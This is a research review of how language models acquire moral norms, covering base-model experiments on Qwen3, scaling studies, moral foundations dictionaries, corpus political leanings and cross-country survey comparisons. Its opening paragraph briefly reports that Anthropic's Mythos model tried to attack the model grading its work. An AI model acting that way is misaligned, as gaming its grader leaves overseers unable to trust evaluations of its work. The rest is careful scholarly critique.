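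It is also unclear what would refute the view. Law suggests that it would be in doubt if changing how a prompt frames a situation made no difference to base models' tendency towards human behaviour. But a pure mimic with no leaning of its own would also respond to framing, so this test can't distinguish the two views. Law also interprets misconduct by Anthropic's Mythos model, such as trying to attack the model grading its work, as the kind of corner-cutting people do under pressure. If good and bad conduct both count as inherited from people, few observations could contradict the theory. The prediction about model size is more useful because it could turn out to be false.

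### A small test on Qwen3

*Are base models aligned by default?* describes a weekend experiment that tests this prediction on five Qwen3 base models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its 28 scenarios put an AI assistant in a situation where it should refuse or stop, such as a request for an email that impersonates a bank to obtain login details. Each prompt ends with "I would choose to". The experimenter then took the 20 most probable next tokens and added up the probabilities of verbs on two lists, one for refusing and similar responses and one for complying:

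P(pro-social) = P(refusing verbs) / (P(refusing verbs) + P(complying verbs))

Other versions of the prompt began the last sentence with "As a moral person" or "As an immoral person".

| Parameters | P(pro-social), plain prompt | Difference between "moral" and "immoral" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 4 billion | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 8 billion | 0.67 | 0.84 |
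| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The last column shows that the larger models distinguish a moral speaker from an immoral one more sharply, which would be expected of any model that imitates text better. The plain prompt is more interesting because it gives no information about the speaker's character. The shift also appears in the absolute probabilities, where the total for refusing verbs rose from 0.002 in the smallest model to 0.115 in the largest, while the total for complying verbs fell from 0.150 to 0.035.

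Even so, the two lists together receive only about 15% of the largest model's probability, so the scores depend heavily on which verbs are on them. When a user asks for an essay with fake citations, the largest model gets a perfect score of 1.00. It gives "refuse" and "decline" a combined probability of about 11%, but it also gives 9% to "write", which isn't on that scenario's list of complying verbs. Counting "write" would lower the score to about 0.55. When a fourteen-year-old asks how to get alcohol, the score is 0.00 at every model size. For the largest model, that score is based on only about 2% of the probability.

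A more serious problem is that the test includes no harmless requests. A model that had merely learned to continue "A user asks me to" with a refusal would do well on nearly all the scenarios. The experiment's control prompt leaves out the scenario, but it also leaves out the mention of a user, so it can't rule out this explanation.

Base models could have learned such refusals from chatbots. Recent web text contains chatbot conversations, and developers may add instruction data before post-training begins, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. A larger model would probably imitate a chatbot's refusals more accurately, which would produce the same trend with size even if the model had learned nothing about refusing from ordinary human writing. A much better test of the prediction would give the models matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests addressed to human characters instead of an AI assistant.

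The experimenter calls the evidence directional and doubts that a base model's completions correspond to the actions of an AI agent. The test measures which norm a model's completions express by default. The smallest Qwen3 model's low score therefore does not prove that it fails to represent the norms, especially since the slightly larger OLMo-2 1B separates moral words from neutral ones very early in training.

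### Stronger evidence on size

The moral benchmarks of Alizadeh and colleagues provide better evidence about base models because they contain thousands of claims with human labels. When both Llama models answered directly, the larger one did clearly better on the Norm Bank. This lead could partly reflect skill at answering questions, since the smaller model did much better with ICM, a method that searches for a coherent set of labels. But the larger model was still ahead with ICM, scoring about 12 percentage points higher on average across the four parts of ETHICS.

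Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and factors other than size also matter. OLMo2-13B did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Alizadeh and colleagues say Mistral-7B did too, although it was far behind the large Llama model on utilitarian questions. Differences in training text or method could explain why some smaller models do so well.

The widest range of sizes comes from Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which covers 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto gave each model 5,000 or 10,000 such dilemmas and estimated how strongly nine factors affected its choices, including age, the number of lives at stake and whether pedestrians were crossing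 legally. The distance *D* between a model's nine estimates and those for people fell with the number of parameters *S*:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in model size reduces the distance from people by about 21%, so halving it takes roughly a thousandfold increase. Size alone explains about half of the variation between models in this analysis. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people than other models of the same size, especially among smaller models.

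This trend is much better documented than the one in Qwen3, but it provides little evidence about pretraining. Takemoto chose instruction-tuned versions over base models because base models often respond unreliably to such prompts. Larger models' answers may be closer to people's because the models learned more from their pretraining corpus, because post-training worked better on them, or because they understood the dilemmas better. The human estimates also combine answers from 233 countries and territories, so a model could move closer to the average while moving further from the views of people in many of those places.

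## What kinds of text supply the norms

Two models of the same size can learn different norms if their developers train them on different text. A pretraining corpus typically mixes books, news, forum threads, encyclopedia articles and other web pages, whose writers treat morality differently. Reporters describe a theft, forum users argue about whether the thief had an excuse, and encyclopedia editors define the offence. Researchers have measured the moral content of some of these genres and compared corpora with models' answers. A few have also trained copies of one model on different texts, and only this method can show that the text caused a difference.

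### Measuring the moral content of text

People overestimate how often they talk about morality. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023), Americans estimated on average that 21.5% of their conversations touch on it. But when 542 people carried a device that recorded random snippets of their day, trained annotators found moral content in only 4.7% of about 51,000 snippets. A classifier found it in 2.2% of about 112,000 Facebook posts. If other text is similar, most of a training corpus contains no explicit moral judgments, and a small genre in which people constantly judge one another could supply a large share of those that do appear. These figures probably miss many norms that writers presuppose without stating, and a model can learn from those too.

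The easiest way to measure the moral content of a large corpus is to count words from a moral foundations dictionary, which assigns each word to a foundation. Every "deceive", for example, might add one to the count for loyalty. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the three most widely used dictionaries, which contain nearly 600, just over 2,000 and about 3,200 words. The first two have only 281 words in common, and 89.5% of the words in the third are in neither of the others. With the largest dictionary, the number of matches in a text correlates at 0.98 with the text's length, so the raw count mostly measures length. A single word can also decide the result, as when one "refuse" gave a 140-word post a score for authority. In the second dictionary, "father" counts towards authority and "mother" towards care, so a family story's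 scores can depend on which parent it mentions.

Even a perfect dictionary would be better at detecting which foundation a text touches on than which side the writer takes, since "she obeyed the law" and "she never obeyed the law" contain the same moral words. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) gives an example from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was at fault. Posts by people judged to be in the right appealed to much the same foundations as posts by people judged to be in the wrong. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers have also used these dictionaries to score text written by models, including GPT-3 and OPT. Those scores have the same weaknesses.

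Human readers can take negation and context into account. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), at least three trained annotators labelled each of 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits. They marked six moral foundations, with fairness split into equality and proportionality, and used "thin morality" for moral judgments that fit none of them. The annotators were undergraduates at a private university, more liberal and from wealthier families than the average American, which could affect what they recognised as a moral concern. Because moral comments were rare, the team took half of its sample from the 5% of comments with the most moral vocabulary, so the corpus can't show how common moral language is on Reddit.

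Annotated collections are too small to describe a whole corpus, so researchers train classifiers on them. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) reports how well one such classifier, CHARM, works on different kinds of text. The results are given as AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a text containing a moral foundation above one without it. CHARM scores 0.91 on Reddit comments and 0.83 on news, two of the genres it was trained on, but 0.77 on crowd workers' rules of thumb and 0.73 on rules written about chatbot replies. An apparent difference between genres may therefore partly reflect how well the classifier works on each. None of the nine collections used for training and testing consists of books or encyclopedia articles.

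### News, tweets and forums

Nguyen and colleagues combined three annotated collections to train their own classifier. The table shows the percentage of items in which at least one annotator identified each moral foundation.

| Foundation | Tweets | News sentences | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 40.6 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| Fairness | 35.9 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Loyalty | 31.1 | 24.4 | 11.1 |
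| Authority | 33.4 | 24.9 | 19.2 |
| Sanctity | 22.3 | 19.9 | 9.8 |

Reddit comments lean towards care and fairness, while loyalty is almost three times as common in the tweets. But the tweets cover seven subjects chosen because they are socially relevant, such as Black Lives Matter and hate speech, and the Reddit sample contains extra moral comments. For the news articles, each annotator received one moral foundation and highlighted the passages that fitted it, which may be why the news percentages are so even. These figures are therefore a poor guide to tweets, news and forums in general.

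Differences within the Reddit collection are easier to interpret because the same small team labelled all the comments using the same manual. The table shows, for eight of the subreddits, how many comments at least half of the annotators linked to care and to authority.

| Subreddit | Care | Authority | Care comments per authority comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/relationship_advice | 418 | 31 | 13.5 |
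| r/AmItheAsshole | 343 | 50 | 6.9 |
| r/confession | 281 | 52 | 5.4 |
| r/antiwork | 304 | 86 | 3.5 |
| r/Conservative (US politics) | 195 | 155 | 1.3 |
| r/politics | 148 | 161 | 0.9 |
| r/worldnews (French politics) | 166 | 192 | 0.9 |
| r/europe (French politics) | 105 | 174 | 0.6 |

The ratio varies more than twentyfold within Reddit. r/Conservative is much closer to r/politics than either is to r/relationship_advice, so the subject of a discussion seems to affect the ratio more than the participants' politics. "Forum text" is therefore too broad a category to have one moral profile. Depending on the subreddits, a developer who adds a million Reddit comments to a corpus could be adding mostly advice about how to treat a partner or mostly arguments about who should govern.

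### Giving models a moral questionnaire

If a corpus has a moral profile, a model trained on it might have a similar one. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, looked for such profiles by giving models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its 30 scored items ask how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, such as whether someone was cruel, or how far the respondent agrees with a statement, such as "I am proud of my country's history". Answers run from 0 to 5, and the score for each foundation is the average of six answers. The researchers put each question to a model 50 times, varying the rating given to an example in the prompt, and kept the most common answer. They then compared the model with groups of people from earlier surveys, using the distance

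D = |care difference| + |fairness difference| + |loyalty difference| + |authority difference| + |sanctity difference|

The human groups were anonymous internet users, American students and Korean students, each divided into liberals, moderates and conservatives.

The study covered four versions of GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3) and Google's PaLM, none of which it identifies as a base model. Google had fine-tuned this PaLM on instructions, and the researchers believed that OpenAI had trained DaVinci3 with human feedback. They don't give the training stage of the other three GPT-3 versions.

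DaVinci2 was closest to conservative internet users, with a distance of 1.23, compared with 4.03 for liberal ones. Babbage, Curie and PaLM were also closest to a conservative group, while DaVinci3 was closest to Korean moderates. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training data may have a slightly conservative bias and that human feedback may have corrected it in DaVinci3.

A simpler explanation is that the models did not distinguish much between the foundations. In these surveys, conservatives give the five foundations fairly similar weight, while liberals put care and fairness well above the rest. Suppose conservatives scored 3 on every foundation and liberals scored 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1. A model that answered "3" to every question would be at a distance of 0 from conservatives and 6 from liberals, whatever its training text contained. DaVinci2's profile was fairly even, though care and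 fairness were highest and authority was lowest. Telling the model that it was politically conservative also increased its distance from conservative internet users from 1.23 to 2.44, mainly because it gave fairness too little weight. This would be odd if its default answers came from an accurate representation of conservative morality.

To test stability, the researchers put one of 50 random dialogues from novels before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's scores for fairness and loyalty hardly changed, but those for care and authority varied more. PaLM's scores were steadier overall. The profile therefore does not depend only on one prompt. Deliberately chosen prompts had much larger effects, including on simulated charitable donations. DaVinci2's average donation was $145 after the prompt "You would sacrifice yourself for your country" and $24 after "You are politically conservative".

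Yu and colleagues found a distinct direction for each of the five foundations in the hidden states of seven base models, so a model with a flat questionnaire profile may still represent the foundations separately.

Newer results point the other way, but they come from assistants rather than base models. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 post-trained models rate the wrongness of short scenarios, such as a student copying answers in an exam, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and those of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. Takemoto, by contrast, found that larger models came closer to people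 in crash dilemmas.

The two studies used different models, surveys and human samples, so their results don't show that models moved from conservative to liberal between 2023 and 2025. Models from the same company also tended to resemble one another. Kirgis notes that this is consistent with an effect of post-training, but that the study cannot establish the cause.

### Comparing a corpus with the model trained on it

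Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more directly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, though for political views, which overlap only partly with moral norms. They sampled documents from the pretraining corpora of three open models, leaving out code and mathematics, and used two other language models to classify each document's political leaning.

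| Corpus | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining) | Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

On average, only 5.4% of the documents leaned left or right. In both checks against human labels, the classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be greater.

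The researchers then measured views on eight policy issues, such as migration, the environment and the welfare state. A corpus's stance on an issue is

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

so 60 documents in favour and 20 against give a stance of 0.5. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, with varied wordings and instructions. The stances of corpora and models had a correlation of 0.88, and most base models already showed the pattern before post-training.

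This is what we would expect if models absorb the opinions in their training text, but it is weak evidence that a particular corpus caused a particular model's views. There are only eight issues, and the corpora had very similar stances on them, so Pythia's answers would probably match Olmo 3's corpus almost as well as its own. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers have to change the text and keep the model the same.

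### Continued training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each on six collections of similar size. The collections contained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and from Reddit. They removed posts that a classifier labeled hateful.

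They measured the result with the political compass test, which has 62 statements. Some are close to moral norms, such as the claim that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. The test gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa filled the gap in "I … with this statement", while GPT-2 wrote a reply and another model judged whether it agreed with the statement.

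The models generally shifted left or right to match the leaning of the text they were trained on. In the most striking case, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most other shifts were small, and training RoBERTa for longer or on more text did not push it to the extremes. Because each model started from the same parameters every time, these shifts are much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

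The comparison between genres is less certain. For RoBERTa, training on Reddit text changed the social score by an average of 1.60 and the economic score by 0.61, while training on news changed the social score by 0.64 and the economic score by 0.90. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because people on social media argue more about culture, while news outlets cover the economy. But if one of the three Reddit collections moved the social score by 6.00 points, the average size of the three shifts must be at least 2.00. Shifts in opposite directions probably cancel out in the reported 1.60, in which case it doesn't measure how strongly Reddit text influences a model.

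The text also affected what RoBERTa learned later. The researchers trained each version to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples. On hate speech against LGBTQ+ people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 90.2 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.4. On hate speech against Christians, the version trained on right-leaning news scored highest, at 89.6, compared with 87.8 for left-leaning news. These gaps are small, but they suggest that unlabelled text can influence how a model applies a standard it learns later.

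Feng and colleagues also found that BERT and related models were more socially conservative than GPT models. They suggest that this is because books made up much of the training text of the older BERT models, while the newer GPT models trained mostly on web pages. This is only a hypothesis, because the two groups also differ in architecture and in how the researchers measured their views, and some of the GPT models had received human feedback.

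### Stories, moral statements and Darwin

Writers can convey a norm through a story or state it outright. Reblitz-Richardson compared the two by fine-tuning an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B (step 1,000) on three texts. One consisted of tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, another repeated simple statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third was non-moral prose by Charles Darwin. Reblitz-Richardson then used linear probes to test how well the model separated sentences with loaded moral words from neutral ones. A lower critical noise means a more fragile distinction.

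| Text | Tokens | Peak probe accuracy | Fragile layers (of 16) | Average critical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 247,000 | 0.740 | 6 | 7.38 |
| Moral statements | 500,000 | 0.750 | 10 | 5.63 |
| Darwin | 420,000 | 0.750 | 7 | 6.94 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all three texts and no higher than the roughly 0.80 that the checkpoint had reached before fine-tuning, so neither the stories nor the statements made the distinction easier to read. The statements did leave the distinction fragile in more layers, but part of this difference came from the scale of the hidden states, as in Reblitz-Richardson's earlier comparison of layers. After a correction for scale and a finer measurement, critical noise was still lower for the statements (1.37) than for the other two texts (1.75 and 1.87). The estimated gap between stories and statements was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from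 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

Darwin's prose did about as well as the fairy tales, so the tales' moral content made no visible difference, and the experiment doesn't show that stories teach morality better than rules do. The harm probably came from repetition, since the model largely memorised the statements. A fourth text that repeated non-moral sentences, such as "Granite is hard", would test this explanation. The experiment used far less text than a pretraining corpus contains, and its probes tested loaded words rather than whole situations.

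### Books, encyclopedias and the wider web

These experiments cover partisan news, Reddit, fairy tales and one scientific author, and the longer study of the Moral Choice Machine also included religious and constitutional texts. These experiments don't isolate the contribution of modern books, encyclopedias or ordinary web pages.

*LibertyMFD* (2022) describes earlier work that paired Wikipedia pages with pages on the same subjects in Conservapedia, a conservative alternative, to find words associated with liberty. Researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a model on the Wikipedia pages and another on the Conservapedia pages, which would keep subject and genre fairly constant. To measure what encyclopedias contribute as a genre, they would have to train models from scratch on corpora of equal size with and without encyclopedias, and do the same for books and forums.

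General web pages are probably the most important source because there are so many of them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo-2-32B for passages that matched its answers to moral questions, and 67 to 75% of the top matches came from a general web crawl. But that crawl also makes up most of the model's pretraining text, so randomly chosen passages would usually come from it too.

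## English models asked about the norms of 55 countries

English-language text describes life in almost every country, so a model trained on it could learn that people in one place accept divorce and people in another condemn it. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) tested how much Sentence-BERT, GPT-3 and three sizes of GPT-2 had learned about such differences. Only the GPT-2 models are strictly base models. Sentence-BERT had received extra training on labelled sentence pairs, and OpenAI had fine-tuned the GPT-3 version, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions.

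### Two surveys as yardsticks

The World Values Survey (WVS) asks samples of people in many countries the same questions. In its seventh wave, people in 55 countries rated 19 acts, including divorce, abortion and accepting a bribe, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). Ramezani and Xu averaged each country's answers for each act and rescaled the averages to run from −1 to 1, which gave 1,028 ratings.

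Their second source was a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It covered about 40 countries and eight topics, such as gambling and drinking alcohol. Respondents called each topic morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Scoring these answers as 1, −1 and 0 gave another 312 ratings.

### Scoring one country and one topic

For Sentence-BERT, the researchers computed the embedding of a phrase such as "getting a divorce in Kenya" and projected it onto Schramowski and colleagues' moral direction. For the GPT models, they completed the sentence "In [country] [topic] is …" with five pairs of opposite judgments: always or never justifiable, right or wrong, morally good or bad, ethically right or wrong, and ethical or unethical. The score is an average over the five pairs:

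score = average of ln(P(last token of approving version) / P(last token of disapproving version))

They also gave GPT-3 multiple-choice questions about what people in each country believe, and averaged five replies.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gives the average WVS answer on wife-beating in Kenya as 3.44, which rescales to 2 × (3.44 − 1) / 9 − 1 = −0.46. After the prompt "In Kenya for a man to beat his wife is", a model might give "right" a probability of 0.004 and "wrong" 0.020. This pair would score ln(0.004 / 0.020) = −1.61. If the other four pairs scored −0.80, −1.20, 0.10 and −0.99, the average would be −0.90, meaning that the model's predictions lean towards condemning the act.

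Those probabilities are invented, but Ziaei reports real answers from two newer post-trained models. GPT-4o answered 1 for every simulated respondent in every country, and so did a version of Tulu 3 70B that Ziaei had fine-tuned on other WVS questions. An answer of 1 becomes −1 on the rescaled range, which is two points long. For Kenya, that is too strict by more than half a point.

In one of the five pairs, "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", both phrases end in the same word, so the formula compares how predictable "justifiable" is after "always" and after "never". It doesn't measure whether "always" or "never" is more likely, which would be more relevant.

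### High agreement with English speakers, lower agreement with the world

Ramezani and Xu first checked the scores against the "English norms" from the BERT work, answers from 234 online participants. They then compared the scores to the two surveys, both with and without a country named in the prompt.

| Model and method | English norms | WVS, no country | WVS, country named | Pew, no country | Pew, country named |
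|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3, log-probability | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

Sentence-BERT and the two smaller GPT-2 models also did well on the English norms (0.79 to 0.80). Without a country name, they reached only 0.18 to 0.21 on the WVS and about zero on Pew.

The drop from about 0.8 to 0.4 overstates how much less the models know about other countries. The English norms include acts such as killing people, which almost everyone condemns, while the surveys mostly cover acts that people disagree about. The models might have done worse on divorce and euthanasia even if every respondent had been American.

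On the WVS, naming the country raised GPT-3's correlation by at most 0.06 compared with leaving it out, and slightly lowered GPT-2 Large's. A model can get a positive correlation just by scoring theft as worse than divorce everywhere, and most of the WVS result seems to come from general knowledge of this kind. Naming the country helped much more on Pew. GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, so its training text included some of this material, but the ratings it generated for countries did not match the real ones.

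### Which topics divide the world

A model's scores might reflect the disagreement about abortion but put countries on the wrong sides. To test whether the amount of disagreement in the scores matches that in people's ratings, Ramezani and Xu calculated the standard deviation of each topic's ratings across countries, did the same for the model's scores, and correlated the two sets of standard deviations across topics.

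On the WVS, the correlation was 0.62 for Sentence-BERT, 0.58 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.73 for GPT-2 Medium. GPT-3 showed no significant correlation, and by its scores, stealing property was more divisive than abortion. No model had a significant correlation on Pew, which has only eight topics.

Changing the prompt to "People in [country] believe [topic] is …" lowered GPT-2 Medium's correlation from 0.73 to −0.36, which suggests that its advantage over GPT-3 did not reflect a better representation of which topics countries disagree on. With only 19 topics and such sensitivity to the prompt, these results are weak evidence either way.

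### Errors for Western and other countries

The models' scores matched the survey better for rich Western countries than for the rest, and better for Europe, North America and Oceania than for Africa, Asia and South America. This remained true when the researchers compared equal numbers of countries. The WVS ratings for North America and Europe correlate at 0.94, so a model that has learned American norms would also do well on Europe.

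Ramezani and Xu standardised the survey ratings and GPT-3's log-probability scores to compare them. For countries outside the rich West, GPT-3 scored abortion, euthanasia, suicide, casual sex, political violence, the death penalty and wife-beating as more acceptable than people there do. For rich Western countries, it scored homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable than people there do.

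Most of this pattern could arise because a model distinguishes too little between countries, which would make strict countries look too permissive and permissive ones too strict. Violence is harder to explain this way, because too little distinction should not make wife-beating look more acceptable in countries such as Kenya, where the survey average is already well above the minimum. A more likely cause is that English text often mentions these countries in connection with violence. The later models in the Kenyan example make the opposite error, perhaps because post-training taught them to condemn wife-beating regardless of who is speaking.

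### What fine-tuning on the surveys gained and cost

Ramezani and Xu also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on individual survey answers, written as sentences such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable." They held back about a fifth of the data for testing, choosing random country–topic pairs, whole countries or whole topics. Before fine-tuning, the model's correlation with the English norms was 0.80.

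| Survey | Held back for testing | Correlation before | Correlation after | English norms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | Random pairs | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| WVS | Countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| WVS | Topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Pew | Random pairs | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Pew | Countries | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Pew | Topics | −0.15 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

These are large gains for a model with 117 million parameters, and they extend to countries and topics that it had not seen in fine-tuning. The model had already seen how dozens of other countries rate the same topics, and repeating the average rating would often be nearly right, so the figures for unseen countries are less impressive than they look. Predicting unseen WVS topics was harder. Fine-tuning improved accuracy for every group of countries, but the model was still more accurate for Western ones.

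Ramezani and Xu describe the loss on the English norms as a trade-off between knowing many cultures and knowing one. The loss could also be ordinary forgetting, since training a small model on thousands of nearly identical sentences may damage its other abilities whatever the sentences are about. Fine-tuning the model on American answers alone would show whether the other countries' answers contributed to the loss.

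### What scale and instruction tuning changed

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, June 2025) applied the method to 20 models. The table shows some of the resulting correlations.

| Model | Parameters | Scoring | WVS | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | Log-probability | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | Log-probability | 0.01 | −0.26 |
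| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 9 billion | Log-probability | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Falcon, instruction-tuned | 40 billion | Log-probability | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | Log-probability | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.3, instruction-tuned | 70 billion | Log-probability | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | Direct rating | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | Not published | Direct rating | 0.47 | 0.68 |

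Size alone evidently didn't help, since Llama 2 did far worse than the smallest GPT-2. Instruction tuning looks more promising, but Llama 3.3 is an exception. GPT-4o's lead may come from an easier method, because the researchers asked it for a number from −1 to 1 instead of measuring its log-probabilities.

Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, used both methods on 20 post-trained models. For the direct rating, they told the model to recall the country's norms on the topic, reason step by step and then give a score. This produced higher correlations than log-probability scoring for every model, by an average of 0.10 for the WVS and 0.17 for Pew. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.90 on the WVS and GPT-4o reached 0.89. The average correlation across all the models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others.

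These numbers are much higher than GPT-3's, but some are puzzling. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.66 on the WVS with log-probabilities, compared with 0.04 for the same model in the June study. The two studies used slightly different word pairs and treated missing answers differently, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. *EvalMORAAL* also lists log-probability scores for GPT-4o, although the June study reported that OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities needed.

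Ziaei compared Llama 3.1 70B with its own base version under the same conditions, which neither study had done. Each model received short descriptions of real WVS respondents in 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions. The base model was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions and 50.6% at the end of post-training. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%, about the same as GPT-4o. In this model family, general instruction tuning added almost nothing to the accuracy of predictions about people in different countries, though it may still make a model easier to question.

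### Western norms as the default

A model could have a Western default in two senses. It might express Western norms when the prompt names no country, or fall back on them when it has learned too little about the country the prompt names.

There is good evidence for the first kind in post-trained models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of five GPT models whose answers most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt reduces this bias but does not remove it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises earlier work in which naming the country brought answers closer to local ones for over 70% of countries.

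Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* that when GLM-4-9B, a Chinese chat model, simulated Iraqis, its answers were closer to real Americans' answers than to real Iraqis' on more than half of the questions. In one of their examples, over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans trust their family completely, and the model predicted around 40% for both. That is closer to the American figure, but a model that merely tended to avoid predicting near-unanimous answers would make the same error.

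*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three frontier models on personal dilemmas in ten countries. Their advice was more individualistic than people's answers to the World Values Survey, with the largest gap for Nigeria. For Japan, however, it was less individualistic, apparently because the models relied on an outdated picture of the country. A default to Western values would not explain that error. All of these models had gone through post-training, so their lean toward individualism may not come from the pretraining corpus.

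### Three explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation for the gap between Western countries and others is that the corpus contains little text about some of the others. Jian and colleagues found that, across 59 countries, most of the nine chat models they tested were more accurate for countries with higher GDP per person and more internet use. Rich countries probably produce more text and have more written about them. But many of them also have norms close to American ones, so a model that assumes Western norms by default would show the same correlation even if the corpus covered every country equally. None of these studies counted how often the training text discusses each country's norms, though this is now possible for models with open corpora, such as Olmo 3.

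Another possibility is that there is enough text but outsiders wrote it. Ramezani and Xu suggest that a model would learn different things from an American describing another country's customs than from a local describing them in English. The errors about violence and about Japan fit this explanation, since both resemble foreign stereotypes. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has compared models trained on the two kinds of text. Kenya, Nigeria and India all have large English-language presses, so researchers could train one copy of a model on local newspapers and another on foreign coverage of the same countries.

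The third explanation, that the prompts fail to draw out what the models have learned, has the most direct support. In Ramezani and Xu's work, the "People in [country] believe" prompt cut GPT-3's correlation on the WVS from 0.41 to 0.08. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) found that the smallest GPT-2's correlation ranged from −0.39 to 0.14 depending on which of the five word pairs the prompt used. The lowest figure came from "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", the pair with the same last word. The language of the question also matters. When Jian and colleagues asked one model about Jordan in English, it predicted that everyone would choose freedom over security, but when they asked in Arabic, it predicted that 79% would choose security, close to the real 90%.

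Poor prompts can explain much of the low overall correlation in the early studies, but probably not the whole regional gap, which was still 0.21 in *EvalMORAAL*, where models gave reasoned answers. When Jian and colleagues gave models a group's real answers to three related questions, almost every model's accuracy became more even across countries. This suggests that the models either lacked the information or had not used it, so all three explanations remain possible.

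### Whether a national average is the right target

Country is a sensible unit to start with because, in the WVS data, Jian and colleagues found that answers differed more between countries than between groups defined by gender, age, education or income. But few people in a country may hold its average view. Kenyan answers about wife-beating average 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95, so opinions vary widely. A model that predicted 3.44 for every Kenyan would get a perfect score in the correlation studies but miss this disagreement.

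Ziaei also measured spread by dividing the standard deviation of a model's predictions by that of the real answers, so a perfect match would score 1. The Llama 3.1 70B base model scored 1.21 for five Western countries and 1.22 for seven others, which means it exaggerated disagreement almost equally in both groups. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores fell to 0.81 and 0.43. The regional gap in spread therefore appeared during post-training, at least in this model family. A wide spread does not prove knowledge, and the base model's individual predictions were further off on average than those of the tuned versions. But its overall distribution of answers was the closest to the human one of any model in the study.

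GPT-4o may also have had information about the disagreement over wife-beating, even though its answers were identical. When Ziaei asked it to state how the answers would be distributed and then sampled from that distribution, the sampled answers varied. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, which is unsurprising because always choosing the most common answer maximises exact matches.

Papadopoulou and colleagues, like the June 2025 study, counted "don't know" and missing WVS answers as 0 when averaging, although the strictest answer on the scale is 1. If a fifth of a country's respondents decline to answer and the rest average 5, the country's score drops to 4. Countries where people avoid talking about sex would therefore look stricter than they are.

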